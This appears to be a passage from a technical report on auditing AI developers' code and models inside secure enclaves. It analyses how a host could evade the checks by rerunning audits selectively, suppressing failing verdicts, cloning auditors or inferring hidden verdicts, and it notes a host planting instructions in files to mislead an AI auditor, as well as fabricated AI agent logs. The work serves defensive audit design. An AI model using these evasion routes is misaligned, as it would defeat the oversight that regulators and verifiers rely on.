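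A private exchange between the verifier and the host may not convince anyone else. Lim and Yong note that a third party would need authenticated evidence of the messages. A beacon makes the random value public, but its timestamp does not show when the host's commitment became binding. Someone still has to record the commitment before the beacon publishes the value.

Fair randomness still leaves room for abuse by the verifier. In Cankaya's design, the verifier's computer handles the host's confidential data and could deliberately report a wrong result. The three computers would then disagree and release no verdict, so the presence or absence of a verdict could reveal one bit of that data to the verifier. The draft therefore has the parties agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

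The host can run the inspector as soon as it knows a, so it learns the verdict before the verifier does. If the verdict is a fail, the host can send nothing.

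## Registering every run and treating missing results

When a deadline passes without a certificate, the verifier does not know why. The developer's machine may have lost power, or the developer may have seen a failing result and deleted it. To respond sensibly, the verifier needs to know which runs took place, and the agreement has to state what happens when a run produces no result.

A verifier's record is complete if it includes every run that counts, whether the run passed, failed, crashed or produced no result. The parties have to define which runs count. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research, set its rule in advance. A run counted as soon as the researchers sent its start message, and they could not exclude or repeat it after seeing the result. An inspection agreement can use the same rule for attested runs, but the rule can't cover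 rehearsals on a private copy of the inspector, because those leave no trace to register.

### Why the host's own log is not enough

If the host keeps a signed, hash-chained log of its runs and the verifier holds a recent copy of the last hash, the host can't alter or remove an old entry unnoticed. This protects the log's integrity, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that integrity doesn't guarantee completeness. Applied to the running example, the proof compares two histories. In one, the developer runs the inspector once and passes. In the other, the developer runs it twelve times, fails eleven times and logs only the pass. The log can be the same in both, so a rule based only on the log can't distinguish them. Stronger signatures would not help, because the failed runs were never logged.

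Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues, who made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Some designs openly leave this problem unsolved. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that funding agencies score applications with an AI model in an enclave and add each signed result to an append-only log. The agency records the application's hash beforehand but doesn't record each time an evaluation starts, so it could score one application three times and log only the score it prefers.

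The remedy is to have someone other than the host record each run before it starts. Numbering the records also helps. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of AI agents, numbers the entries on each channel in sequence, so an omitted entry leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels the system monitors.

### Job identifiers and single-use authorisations

The verifier applies this idea to inspections by giving each one a job identifier. For example, it opens job 57, records what the inspector must examine and by when, and accepts only one result under that number. If no result arrives, the job stays open in the verifier's register, where the host can't remove it.

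The verifier should open jobs on a published schedule, so that a missed date is noticeable. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the online services that an AI agent uses sign receipts for its actions. If the agent contacts none of them, its owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests adding a regular "heartbeat" receipt, whose absence would be noticeable in the same way.

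Like a nonce, a job identifier limits the number of results but not the number of runs. To limit runs, the verifier has to withhold something the inspector needs and release it only once.

*Confidential Federated Computations* describes such a single-use authorisation in Google's system for analysing data from phones. Each phone encrypts its data so that only an enclave called the ledger can decrypt them, and attaches a policy stating which programs may read the data and how many times. The ledger gives an approved program the decryption key, records the use, and refuses further requests once the limit is reached. If the operator restarts the ledger to erase this record, the ledger also loses its private key, and the data become unreadable.

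Google needs the limit because the system adds random noise to its published statistics to protect individuals. An operator who repeated an analysis with fresh noise could average the noise away. Reusing the same noise would not be enough, because the operator could run the analysis with and without one person's data and compare the results. A host that edits its code between runs of a deterministic inspector exploits the same weakness.

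In an inspection, the host already has the code, so the verifier can't withhold it. The verifier can instead withhold the admission message used against cloning, or the secret test questions, and release either to the key of one running inspector. If that inspector crashes, the host must request another authorisation.

### Append-only public logs

The verifier's own register is enough if all parties trust the verifier. Otherwise, they can use a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no changes. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

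The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. A log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. Independent witnesses sign each root so that the operator can't show different logs to different people.

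An inclusion proof covers one entry. If the log holds twenty entries for job 57 and the operator returns ten, all ten will pass the check. Figuera describes three ways to close this gap:

- The operator signs a statement that its answer includes every matching entry up to a given log size.
- The verifier downloads the whole log and searches it.
- The submitter sends every entry to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide it.

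Figuera considers the download burdensome, but an inspection agreement produces few entries. One of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes, and ten thousand entries of that size take up less than 5 megabytes.

None of these methods reveals a run that the host never submitted, but the inspector can enforce registration. Its measured code can open the codebase only after it receives an inclusion proof for a start entry that contains the job identifier *j* and the inspector's own public key *pk*. Every attested run that reads the code then has a start entry. Because each inspector has a fresh key, a second copy can't use the first one's entry. A start entry without a result means that the run crashed or the host suppressed the result.

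### NoCherry: registration without a single trusted party

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, spreads the register over several independent servers. They designed it for owners of private datasets, such as secret test questions for AI models, who want to demonstrate the quality of the data by disclosing a random sample. The servers fix the dataset before anyone knows which items the sample will contain:

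1. The owner hashes each item together with a secret random value, called a salt, so that outsiders can't test guesses about an item against its hash.
2. It signs a commitment containing the hashes, the sampling rate, a name, and the number *a* of the current round of a public randomness beacon.
3. It sends the commitment to all the servers at once. A server accepts it only if the beacon has not yet published round *a* + 2 and no different commitment has the same name.
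4. When round *a* + 2 appears, each server combines its value with the hash of the commitment to select the sample, and signs a receipt.
5. The owner discloses the selected items and their salts. Anyone can then check the receipts, recompute the selection and match the items to the hashes.

The beacon is drand, a network of independent operators that publishes a value every three seconds. No one can predict or choose the value unless a threshold number of the operators collude.

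Fixing the round in the commitment keeps the servers in agreement without communication between them. If each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, small network delays would produce different samples. In a test with three servers and deliveries spread over 1.5 seconds, the samples differed in 30 of 60 trials. With the round fixed, all 807 accepted submissions used the intended round.

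**Repeated draws.** Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100. The sample misses all the bad items with probability 0.35. An owner could register five commitments to the same data, differing only in their salts, and present the one with the best sample. Its chance of escape would then be

1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 0.88

With 50 bad items, five attempts raise the owner's chance of passing only from 0.0045 to 0.022, so repetition helps the owner most when violations are rare. Repetition also weakens deterrence. A 10 per cent sample catches a single bad item one time in ten, so the penalty must be at least nine times the gain from cheating to deter the owner. With five hidden attempts, the penalty must be almost 100,000 times the gain.

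Allowing only one commitment per name prevents such repetition. A name consists of the owner's public key, a label and a sequence number. The verifier fixes the name and a list of required servers in advance, and demands a receipt from every server on the list. An honest server signs only one commitment under each name, so if even one required server is honest, a second commitment cannot collect all the receipts.

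The owner can compute its sample as soon as the beacon publishes the value, before the verifier has seen a receipt. If the sample contains bad items, the owner might abandon the draw by discarding the receipts, claiming that a server never answered, and asking for a new name. That excuse would be believable because honest attempts can also fail. In tests with staggered deliveries, only 39 of 70 trials succeeded at all three servers when the software took the round number from a public relay, which often lagged. When the software also used its own clock, 126 of 140 succeeded.

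The verifier therefore queries every required server for what it has registered under the old name. If any server holds a commitment with the owner's signature, the owner must complete that audit or fail it. The owner also fails if the servers hold two different signed commitments. The verifier accepts a new name only if all the servers respond and none lists the old name. The owner can't hide a commitment that could have collected every receipt, because the honest server must have it on record.

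Under this rule, an honest owner can be unable to complete the audit or start again if one server registers the commitment and another is down. Requiring more servers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but also that at least one is unavailable. If each server independently misses 2 per cent of commitments, at least one server will miss the commitment in about 6 per cent of audits with three servers and 18 per cent with ten. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later beacon round to give commitments more time to arrive.

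NoCherry also depends on the following assumptions:

- **Identity.** Anyone can create new keys, so someone must tie each key to an accountable party. The first planned deployment, a video benchmark, will admit one invited participant per institution.
- **Honest servers.** At least one required server must record times correctly, enforce the name rule and report all its registrations. A receipt does not reveal whether a server backdated it.
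- **Population.** The hashes fix the items that the owner included. They don't show whether it left any out.

The tests used servers on a local network, so they did not measure delays between distant servers.

An inspection could use NoCherry, which needs neither an enclave nor an AI model, as its register. The developer would commit to its codebase hash *x* under a name that contains the job identifier, and the beacon's value would be the challenge *c*. If the developer learned from *c* that its code would fail, it could no longer claim that the registration had not gone through.

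### Blaming a crash

Even if the start of a run is registered, the host can read a failing certificate, delete it, report a power failure and ask for another attempt. Cryptographers call this a selective abort. If the verifier allows two retries without penalty, each with new random choices, a violator's chance of a false pass rises from 5 to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³), and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 19 to about 7. If 2 per cent of runs crash independently, an honest host needs a second retry for only one job in 2,500.

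Restarting an exactly repeatable inspector under the same challenge is harmless because the verdict can't change. Retries become dangerous when the verifier issues a new challenge or when the verdict can vary under the same one.

The timing of a crash also matters. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) presents a protocol for checking research results produced by AI agents. Every attempt that starts stays on the record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures. A rule fixed in advance allows replacements for some faults that occur before the agent has acted. Similarly, the host can't have learned anything about the verdict from a crash that happened before the inspector opened the codebase, so a replacement is harmless. The inspector could file a second log entry when it opens the code, so that the verifier doesn't have to take the host's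 word for when the crash happened.

Rules written in advance will not cover every case. In one audit, Ning and colleagues had to change how they classified a timeout. They kept the original classification on record beside the new one, and the final decision was the same under both.

### Counting a missing result as a failure

The simplest rule is to count a missing result as a fail, so the host gains nothing by hiding a bad verdict. Karamuk and colleagues recommend this for selected items that the owner doesn't disclose, and point out that audit standards do the same with items the auditor cannot examine.

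Counting missing results as failures also penalizes honest hosts, which sometimes lose results. If 2 per cent of jobs end without one, a developer with monthly inspections will fail one by accident about every four years. Anyone who can cut the developer's power or network shortly before the deadline can also make it fail, and a hostile verifier could claim that the certificate never arrived. The developer can answer that claim by filing the certificate in a public log, whose timestamp should decide whether it was on time. Figuera relies on this timestamp when a service's signing key has been stolen, because the thief can write any date into a receipt but can't change when the log accepted it.

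Zhao is more lenient towards missing records. In one example, an AI agent sends an email that needed prior approval, and the company has lost the approval records for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao calls the case undecidable, because a missing record does not show that the approval never existed, and treats the loss as a separate record-keeping fault.

A missing result doesn't prove that a developer broke the rules, but if undecidable results had no consequences, a host that controls its own records would turn every fail into one. An agreement can address both concerns by treating a developer with no result as not having shown compliance. The developer doesn't get what a pass would have given it, such as permission to release a model, but nobody has to declare that it broke the rules.

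### Encrypting the verdict

The inspector could also encrypt its verdict so that only the verifier can read it. The host would then not know the result when deciding whether to forward it. Discarding results blindly would not help a violator, because whichever result it finally submits would still have a 5 per cent chance of being a false pass.

Even if the verdict *v* is encrypted, the data field used so far, H(*j*, *c*, *x*, *v*, *pk*), can reveal it to the host. The host may know every other input, and *v* has only two possible values, so the host can try both and see which hash matches. The inspector must therefore hash the encrypted verdict instead of *v*, and the encryption must use fresh randomness that the host doesn't know.

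The challenge must be secret too, because a host that knows *c* can compute a deterministic inspector's verdict on its own copy. The verifier can prevent this by encrypting *c* to the enclave's key, but then a public beacon can't supply the challenge.

The main objection is that the host may infer the verdict from the inspector's behaviour:

- **Output size.** A fail with a list of findings is longer than a pass. The inspector can pad every result to the same length. Figuera's receipts have a fixed size because they contain hashes of an action's inputs and outputs instead of the data.
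- **Timing.** An inspector that stops when it finds a bypass finishes early. To hide this, it has to release every result after the same interval. For audits like Rowstron's, that means 85 minutes even when the work takes 20.
- **File requests and memory use.** A host that sees the inspector return repeatedly to the file with the bypass can guess what it found.

*Confidential Federated Computations* leaves timing, message sizes and memory access patterns outside its threat model. An inspection can't ignore them so easily, because even an unreliable guess is valuable. Suppose a violator guesses the verdict correctly 80 per cent of the time and has two free retries. It discards a result when it expects a fail, which happens in 77 per cent of runs, but has to submit the third whatever it expects. Its chance of a false pass is

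0.04 + 0.77 × 0.04 + 0.77² × 0.05 ≈ 10%

The three terms are the chances of passing on the first, second and third runs. The violator gains more than half as much by guessing as it would by reading the verdict.

The host can't see what it is sending, so a faulty inspector could hide pieces of the host's code in the encrypted message. A short, fixed format limits how much could leak. Once the verifier has signed for the message, the inspector can also give the host the contents and the randomness used to encrypt them. The host can then check what it sent, though it can't take the message back.

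*A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) describes a related design by Choudhuri and colleagues that combines enclaves with a public ledger. It prevents any party from taking the output and leaving the others without it, even if most parties are dishonest. In an inspection, the inspector could reveal the verdict to the host only after receiving proof that the encrypted verdict was in the public log. The survey describes having to store the input, output and state on the ledger as a burden. A developer would probably not put its code there, even encrypted, so an inspection would have to use hashes instead.

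### Reporting every attempt

The verifier can also permit retries openly and make the test stricter to compensate. Ning and colleagues divide an allowed probability of error among their audits before they begin, and every audit that starts uses up its share, even if it never finishes. If an inspection agreement allows three attempts and a total false-pass rate of 5 per cent, each attempt can have a false-pass rate of at most about 1.7 per cent.

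One way to meet that limit is to require two passes from two runs in each attempt. If runs are independent, a violator passes a given attempt 0.25 per cent of the time and at least one of three attempts 0.7 per cent of the time. A compliant host passes at least one of three 99.9 per cent of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single run without retries. But a violator that has rehearsed until its code passes 60 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 74 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, so extra attempts weaken the check against such a host even when everyone can see them.

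The correction fails if the number of attempts is wrong. Suppose the parties set the limit at 1.7 per cent for three attempts, but the host secretly makes twenty. Its chance of at least one false pass is then about 29 per cent.

A signed promise is weak protection against registering a study after running it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a preregistration form that asks researchers to confirm they have not begun collecting data, because AI experiments are so easy to rerun that registering afterwards is tempting. The confirmation doesn't guarantee compliance, though it makes a violation more damaging to the researchers' reputation.

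Disclosing changes to a run plan helps readers but doesn't undo the changes. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the researchers had planned five runs. After seeing the results of three, they decided to count an earlier pilot, whose result they also knew, and stopped one run early. They reported this as a deviation. A developer facing the loss of its main product has much less reason to disclose such changes, so the number of attempts should come from registered start entries, not from the host.

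The table compares the three replies for the standard inspector, with a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, a crash rate of 2 per cent and independent runs.

| Reply to a missing result | Violator's chance of a false pass | Effect on an honest host whose run crashes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 5% | It fails the job | About one honest job in 50 fails by accident |
| Encrypt the verdict and allow two retries | 5%, or 10% if the host guesses the verdict correctly 80% of the time | It tries again | Timing, output size and file requests can reveal the verdict |
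| Allow three reported attempts, each with two runs that must both pass | 0.7% | It uses up one attempt | A false count defeats the correction |

The parties can combine these rules. In the running example, the developer could restart the inspector under the original challenge as often as it liked until the deadline. If it needed a new challenge, perhaps because it could not replace a broken machine with an identical one, that would count as another attempt in the register, and the stricter test would apply from the first attempt on. A job still open at the deadline would count as not passed. If the developer left a second job open within a year, the verifier could send people to examine the machine.

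## Published designs for attested audits, checked against the four attacks

Three published designs resemble the inspection in the running example. Schnabl and colleagues test a model on a benchmark, Imamura audits source code, and Rowstron has an AI auditor answer questions about a codebase. In all three, an enclave examines secret material and signs a verdict tied to the material's hash. None has a register of started runs. They differ in whether anyone besides the host must take part in each run, which largely determines how freely the host can repeat runs.

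### Attestable Audits: a benchmark in a rented enclave

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). A customer rents a server, called the parent instance, and splits off some of its processors and memory as an enclave. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The enclave starts, generates a new key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key.
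2. The model's provider checks the report, encrypts the model to that key and sends it in.
3. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the audit code, which it has agreed with a regulator.
4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, so that neither can tamper with the rest of the program.
5. It computes one overall score and requests a second report, which ties the score to the hashes of the model and the audit.
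6. It publishes the score and the report in a transparency log and shuts down.

Another enclave can then serve the model to users. It downloads the audit result from the log and stops if the provider loads a model with a different hash.

The prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. The paper reports an extra cost of 21.7 times over a graphics chip, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary server without an enclave. The researchers expect enclaves that support graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times.

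**Rollback and replay.** Each session starts with blank memory and no stored files, so the host has no old state to restore. Replay is less settled, because Schnabl and colleagues say their protocols, as printed, omit replay prevention. The hashes stop a provider from attaching an older model's score to a newer model. But if the auditor writes a harder test, the provider could keep showing its score from the old one.

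Nitro's reports can fix this because they have an optional field for a nonce, according to AWS, and carry a timestamp. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, advises users to check both. The timestamp comes from Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates the enclave from its parent instance, so the customer who rents the machine can't set it. The certificate that backs each report expires three hours after AWS issues it, so a verifier who reads the log months later must check that the certificate was valid when the log accepted the entry.

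The printed pseudocode also omits the score from the final report, which covers the hashes of the model and the audit, although the text says the report includes the score. This is probably a slip, since the same listing also wrongly unlocks the audit code with the model's key. If a programmer copied the listing literally, the operator of the parent instance could change the score on its way out.

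**Cloning and selective rerunning.** AWS allows up to four enclaves on each parent instance (*What is Nitro Enclaves?*), and a customer can rent many instances. But each enclave has its own key, and a copy can't decrypt test questions that the auditor encrypted to another enclave's key, so an auditor that releases its questions to only one key per audit permits only one run. Schnabl and colleagues don't state such a rule, and an auditor that releases questions for every valid attestation report would allow unlimited runs. The rule also depends on the auditor's independence, since a provider that chooses and pays its auditor may get as many runs as it asks for.

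A provider may also choose among compressed versions of its model. In tests outside the enclave, the model gave 10 toxic replies to 500 prompts when compressed to two bits per weight, 12 at four bits and 11 at eight. These small differences could be due to chance, but with a limit of 11, the four-bit version would fail and the other two would pass. The regulator should set the compression level before the audit.

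The prototype used the seed 1337 for every benchmark. The researchers picked it for their experiment, and the protocol doesn't specify who should choose the seed. The audit code would be a natural place for it, because the provider could neither change it nor read it in advance. Even with the fixed seed, the three processor set-ups got different scores on the knowledge test. A fixed seed should make the random sampling repeat, so either the software didn't apply it consistently or small differences in arithmetic changed the answers.

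**Withheld results.** AWS explains that an enclave can communicate only with its parent instance, so whoever rents that instance carries the score to the log and can drop it. The renter can also shut the enclave down at any time. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model. Their protocol publishes the score unencrypted, so the renter can read it before deciding whether to pass it on. The provider can therefore suppress a bad score if it rents the instance, but not if the auditor or a neutral party does.

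Trail of Bits note that Nitro's security depends on a trustworthy hypervisor, so Amazon, which runs the hypervisor, has to be neutral too. A state that would not send its models to an American data centre would need a different platform.

### Attestable Audit: certificates for source code

Imamura starts from a company that runs a secret program in an enclave. Customers can see the program's measurement, but can't tell what the program does. The design uses one enclave to compile the source code and another to audit it:

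1. The developer runs both enclaves on its source code. One certifies the measurement of the compiled program, and the other certifies the audit verdicts.
2. The developer installs the program.
3. It sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The running program proves its measurement to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the build certificate.
6. It checks the audit certificate.
7. It confirms that both certificates name the same source code and build settings, and that the certified measurement matches the running program.

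The prototype covers only the audit half of step 1. It runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for known security mistakes, inside an SGX enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

Imamura argues that the certificates need no nonce because the developer makes them once and reuses them. That is right for most replays. Step 4 shows what is running now, so if the developer adds a bypass in February, the measurement changes and step 7 fails. The exception is code that the program loads from outside, such as a shared library, which can change without changing the program's own measurement. The verifier needs separate attestation of the surrounding system to detect that. It also has to stop accepting an outdated auditor's measurement, since old verdicts otherwise remain valid.

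When a chip manufacturer withdraws trust in a flawed firmware version, certificates made under it become invalid and the developer has to rerun the audit. This is only an inconvenience with Bandit, which gives the same result on the same code. An AI auditor may reach a different verdict on the rerun, so compliant code may lose its pass, and a developer whose code failed has an official reason to try again.

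The auditor has no saved state to roll back, but the design is open to cloning and selective rerunning. The developer runs the auditor without any outside party and can use as many machines as it likes. Imamura says the auditor issues one certificate for each combination of code and settings, but no mechanism enforces this limit.

The proposed remedy is for verifiers to prescribe the audit settings. How well this works depends on the kind of audit. Bandit applies fixed rules, so under prescribed settings only an edit to the code can change the result. Fuzzing feeds a program random inputs in the hope of crashing it, so results can vary between runs with the same settings. If a campaign of the prescribed length finds a certain flaw 80 per cent of the time, a developer that runs ten campaigns has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one that misses it. Prescribing the random seed would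 prevent this, but the settings are public, so the developer could prepare its code for that seed. Prescribing a prompt likewise doesn't fix an AI auditor's random choices.

The settings also don't cover the private supporting material that a developer may submit, and the verifier sees only a hash of it. This is harmless when the material is a mathematical proof, because the auditor rejects incorrect proofs. But if an AI auditor reads the developer's explanatory notes, the developer can write twenty versions and keep the most persuasive one. A verifier that prescribes an AI audit should also require the field for this material to be empty.

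Because cheap physical attacks can extract signing keys, Imamura recommends that a neutral company host both enclaves. The company could also keep records of every start of the auditor that the developer couldn't delete. These records would do more against selective rerunning than prescribed settings do.

### Agentic Witnessing: questions to an AI auditor

In Rowstron's design, the verifier is present throughout the audit. The verifier's own AI agent breaks a broad question into small ones, which the auditor answers with true, false, unsure or error.

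1. The host signs a ticket containing a nonce that it has drawn, the time, and limits on the number of questions in the session and file requests per question (for example, 40 and 50).
2. It starts the auditor, which generates a key pair and obtains an attestation report covering the key and the ticket.
3. The host gives the auditor a signed list with the hash of every file. The auditor will stop if a file doesn't match.
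4. The verifier checks the report, opens an encrypted connection to the auditor and sends a signed, numbered question.
5. The auditor requests files from the host. Every request and reply goes into a hash chain that both of them sign.
6. The auditor sends its answer to the host, which countersigns the answer and the latest hash.
7. The auditor adds its own signature and sends the result to the verifier.

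At the end, the auditor encrypts a full log of its reasoning so that only the host can read it. The host can produce this log in court.

The host draws the nonce, so the nonce only distinguishes one session from another. The verifier knows that an answer is recent because it has just sent the question over a live connection. Someone who receives the certificate later sees only the nonce and time that the host supplied. The verifier could add its own nonce to each question, since the auditor's final signature already covers the question.

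**The countersignature.** Rowstron wants the host's signature as evidence. A host might hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to ignore errors, and the signature prevents it from later denying what the files contained. But the host sees the answer before signing, and the verifier receives nothing until the host signs. A host that dislikes the answer can therefore switch off the machine and blame a crash. The verifier then knows only that its question went unanswered, which is still more than it would know under Imamura's design.

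The host could instead sign the hash chain before the auditor reveals its answer. This would preserve the evidence about the files and remove the host's veto, although the host could still cut the power.

Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal tools. The checks cover forged messages, replayed messages and a "forked history", in which the host shows the auditor two versions of the same file, but not a host that abandons one session and opens another. They also show that the protocol eventually produces a certificate, assuming "weak fairness", which usually means that a step that remains possible will at some point happen. If this applies to the countersignature, Rowstron has assumed that the host signs.

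A second copy of the auditor can't take over a session because it lacks the first copy's key. But the host can run private sessions in which it acts as the verifier, and learn how its code fares before the real session.

**The limit of 40 questions per session** protects the host. Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most 2 bits, so a session reveals at most 80 bits, too few for a 256-bit encryption key. But the auditor does not keep the count after the session ends, so a verifier that learns one bit per true-or-false question could extract the key in seven sessions. The host can keep its own total because only it can issue tickets. That total should cover all verifiers, since they may share answers. The limit may also be too low for real audits. In the tests, 7 of 21 audits used more than 40 questions in total, and the longest used 54.

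### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron emulated the enclave, so the experiment tested the auditor but not the hardware protection. The auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model on Google's servers, using an account key from the host. The enclave measurement therefore covers only the wrapper around the model, and the host could end an audit by cancelling the key.

The codebases belonged to published computer science papers. The verifier's agent had to settle five questions about each:

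- Does the code implement the paper?
- Did the code produce the paper's results?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Does it implement its cryptography correctly?

In the first round, 37 of the 42 answers to the first two questions were yes, as expected. In the second round, the agent received a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were no. The auditor can therefore recognise an obvious mismatch. It also caught a subtler one when Rowstron audited a draft of the paper against its own code. The draft described limits on questions, but the code did not yet implement those limits.

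The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should have stayed the same. Of these 63 answers, 18 (29 per cent) changed: six on completeness, four on quality and eight on cryptography. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20 per cent, which is correct only if the total also includes the 42 answers about the papers.

Two things changed between the rounds, the paper and the AI models' random choices, so the test can't strictly separate their effects. The wrong paper is an unlikely cause, because the three questions don't include it and the system carries nothing over from one question to the next. A third round with the correct papers would have settled the matter. The verifier's agent also plans its small questions afresh each time, so some of the variation comes from the questions rather than the auditor. An inspector's results might vary less than this figure if the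 list of questions were fixed.

A host that wants a better answer benefits when a no becomes a yes, which happened to 6 of 18 no answers on completeness and cryptography. If every no had a one-in-three chance of changing on each attempt, five more attempts would produce at least one yes 87 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because Rowstron found that the answers that changed were mostly borderline.

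Some of the new answers were also wrong. The auditor's answer on cryptography for one codebase, StreamBox, changed from no to yes, but Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, found that StreamBox's source files were empty. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the auditor's 105 first-round answers, all on the last three questions. It used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so the two may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on the other 94 answers is only moderate evidence that those answers were right.

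### How the designs compare

| | Schnabl and colleagues | Imamura | Rowstron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No defence in the printed protocol, though an old score fits only the same model | Blocked by attesting the running program, except for code loaded from outside | The live connection protects the verifier but not third parties |
| Rollback | No saved state | No saved state | No saved state, but the question count restarts with each session |
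| Cloning | Blocked if the auditor sends its tests to only one key | Open | A copy can't take over a session |
| Selective rerunning | Each run needs the auditor's help | Open, except that fixed-rule tools give the same result for unchanged code | The host can abandon a session and open another, but the verifier notices |
| Source of random choices | A seed in the benchmark settings | The audit tool | The remote model |
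| Who can withhold a result | Whoever rents the parent instance | The developer | The host, after seeing the answer |

### One protocol for the running example

Parts of these designs can be combined with NoCherry, the registration protocol by Karamuk and colleagues. For the June inspection of the serving code, the combination would work as follows:

1. **Announce the job.** The verifier publishes the job identifier j, the inspector's measurement and settings, the permitted hardware, the required registration servers and the deadline. It allows no private supporting material. This prevents selective rerunning by way of different settings or job names. It assumes that the verifier can tie j to one accountable developer.

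2. **Register the code.** The developer registers x, the hash of its codebase, under j with every required server. It can't then edit the code to suit the challenge, which is the form of selective rerunning that defeats a deterministic inspector. At least one server must be honest about times and names. NoCherry normally allows only 2 to 5 seconds to reach all the servers, but an inspection could use a beacon value 1,200 rounds later, which allows an hour.

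3. **Draw the challenge.** The beacon publishes the challenge c. A certificate that contains c can't be older than c, which blocks replay of earlier certificates. This assumes that too few of the beacon's operators collude to predict its output.

4. **Admit one inspector.** The developer starts the inspector, which generates a key pair and reports its public key pk. The verifier admits that key and no other, in a signed message that also gives u, the number of minor breaches the developer has already used up. Copies without an admission can't start work, which blocks cloning. Rollback fails because the inspector gets its history from the verifier and not from the host's disk. The step assumes that the host can't copy a running enclave with its key, and that the verifier keeps its records honestly.

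5. **Run from a fixed seed.** The inspector reads the codebase, checks it against x and derives every random choice from x, c and j. Restarting it then yields the same verdict, so selective rerunning gains nothing. This requires exactly repeatable arithmetic and a work limit that the host can't influence by slowing the machine.

6. **Deliver the verdict.** The inspector returns a pass, a pass with one minor breach or a fail, in a report with this data field:

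   data field = H(j, c, x, u, v, pk)

If no certificate arrives by the deadline, the job counts as not passed, so the developer can't benefit from deleting a failing result. This assumes a public log or another neutral record of when certificates arrive. After a crash, the developer may restart the inspector with the same c, but this requires a new admission, which the verifier records.

7. **Check what is running.** Imamura's build enclave certifies the program that results from x. On days of its own choosing, the verifier sends new nonces to the developer's servers and checks that they run that program. This blocks the replay of June's pass after the code has changed. It assumes that the verifier knows about every server and that attestation also covers code loaded from outside.

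Every step that relies on an attestation report assumes that the hardware's signing keys are safe. The developer gives up a little secrecy in step 6, because the verifier learns whether the code has a minor breach. In return, the inspector needs no sealed file or counter.

Steps 4 and 5 each give some protection if the other fails. If the arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly, a developer that restarts the inspector twenty times still has to ask the verifier for twenty admissions. If the verifier grants admissions too freely, a repeatable inspector still gives the same verdict every time. Neither step stops the developer from rehearsing on a private copy before registering its code.

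Step 5 has the least supporting evidence. Schnabl and colleagues got three different scores from one seed, and Rowstron could not control the remote model's random choices. A useful first experiment would be to start one AI inspector twenty times in a real enclave, with the same codebase and seed, and compare the outputs token by token.
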